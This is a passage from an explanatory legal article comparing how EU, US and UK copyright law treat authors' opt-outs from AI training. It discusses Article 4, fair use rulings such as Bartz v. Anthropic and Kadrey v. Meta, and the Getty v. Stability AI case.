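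Rightsholders respond that the opt-out wrongly puts the burden on them. A reader of Wolters Kluwer's post argued that most of the web was online well before the opt-out rules existed and so carries no machine-readable refusal. The people who wrote those pages may have died, lost access to their sites or never heard of the exception. If a reservation doesn't apply to copies made before it, even those who opt out now are too late for past crawls.

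Schrepel, a competition law scholar, doubts that publishers can refuse freely. Szpunar thinks publishers who can block crawlers have a strong bargaining position, but he acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. Schrepel concludes that a publisher would lose much more by refusing than Google would lose without that publisher. This objection is stronger for chatbot answers than for training, because a site can refuse training through Google-Extended and remain in ordinary search.

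Requiring licences for everything would also have drawbacks. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, warns in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" dominated by foreign multinationals, without solving the problems of creators' consent or revenue sharing. Large companies can pay for archives that a university or a small developer can't afford.

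### The United States: a refusal carries little weight

American copyright law has no counterpart to Article 4. Developers rely on *fair use*, a general defence under which a court considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. An author's refusal isn't one of the four factors. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose, a 1994 case about a song parody, the Supreme Court said that a denial of permission doesn't count against a use that is otherwise fair.

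So the European question about old copies hardly arises under fair use. If training on the photographer's essay is fair use, her objection doesn't change that. If it isn't, the developer needed her permission from the start, whether or not she opted out.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but added that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases because a flood of AI-written works could damage the market for the originals. An opt-out might matter indirectly to this market argument if it shows that an author sells training licences and is losing sales. However, both judges declined to count lost training licence fees as the relevant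 harm.

US law prohibits bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls" access to a work. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI did this by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. The dismissal didn't decide the publisher's main copyright claims.

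The comparison is accurate about the technology, since robots.txt contains instructions for crawlers but does not block them. In the EU, the same file can have legal force because Article 4 requires only a machine-readable refusal from the rightsholder. An American publisher that wants legal protection against access needs a login, a paywall or some other real barrier.

### The United Kingdom: a strict law with a short reach

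UK law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. A company that copies the photographer's essay in Britain to train a commercial model therefore generally needs a licence, even if she has never opted out. In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to Article 4. About 3% of those who answered its online questionnaire supported this, while 88% wanted developers to obtain licences in every case. The government has since shelved the plan.

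In principle, this is the most durable protection of the three, because it doesn't depend on a signal that can disappear, expire or arrive too late. But it applies to copying in the UK, and a developer can train elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model doesn't store the pictures it learned from. Getty obtained permission to appeal. On the High Court's view, a company could train on the photographer's portraits in a country that permits it and then offer the model in Britain, where the same training would have required her consent.
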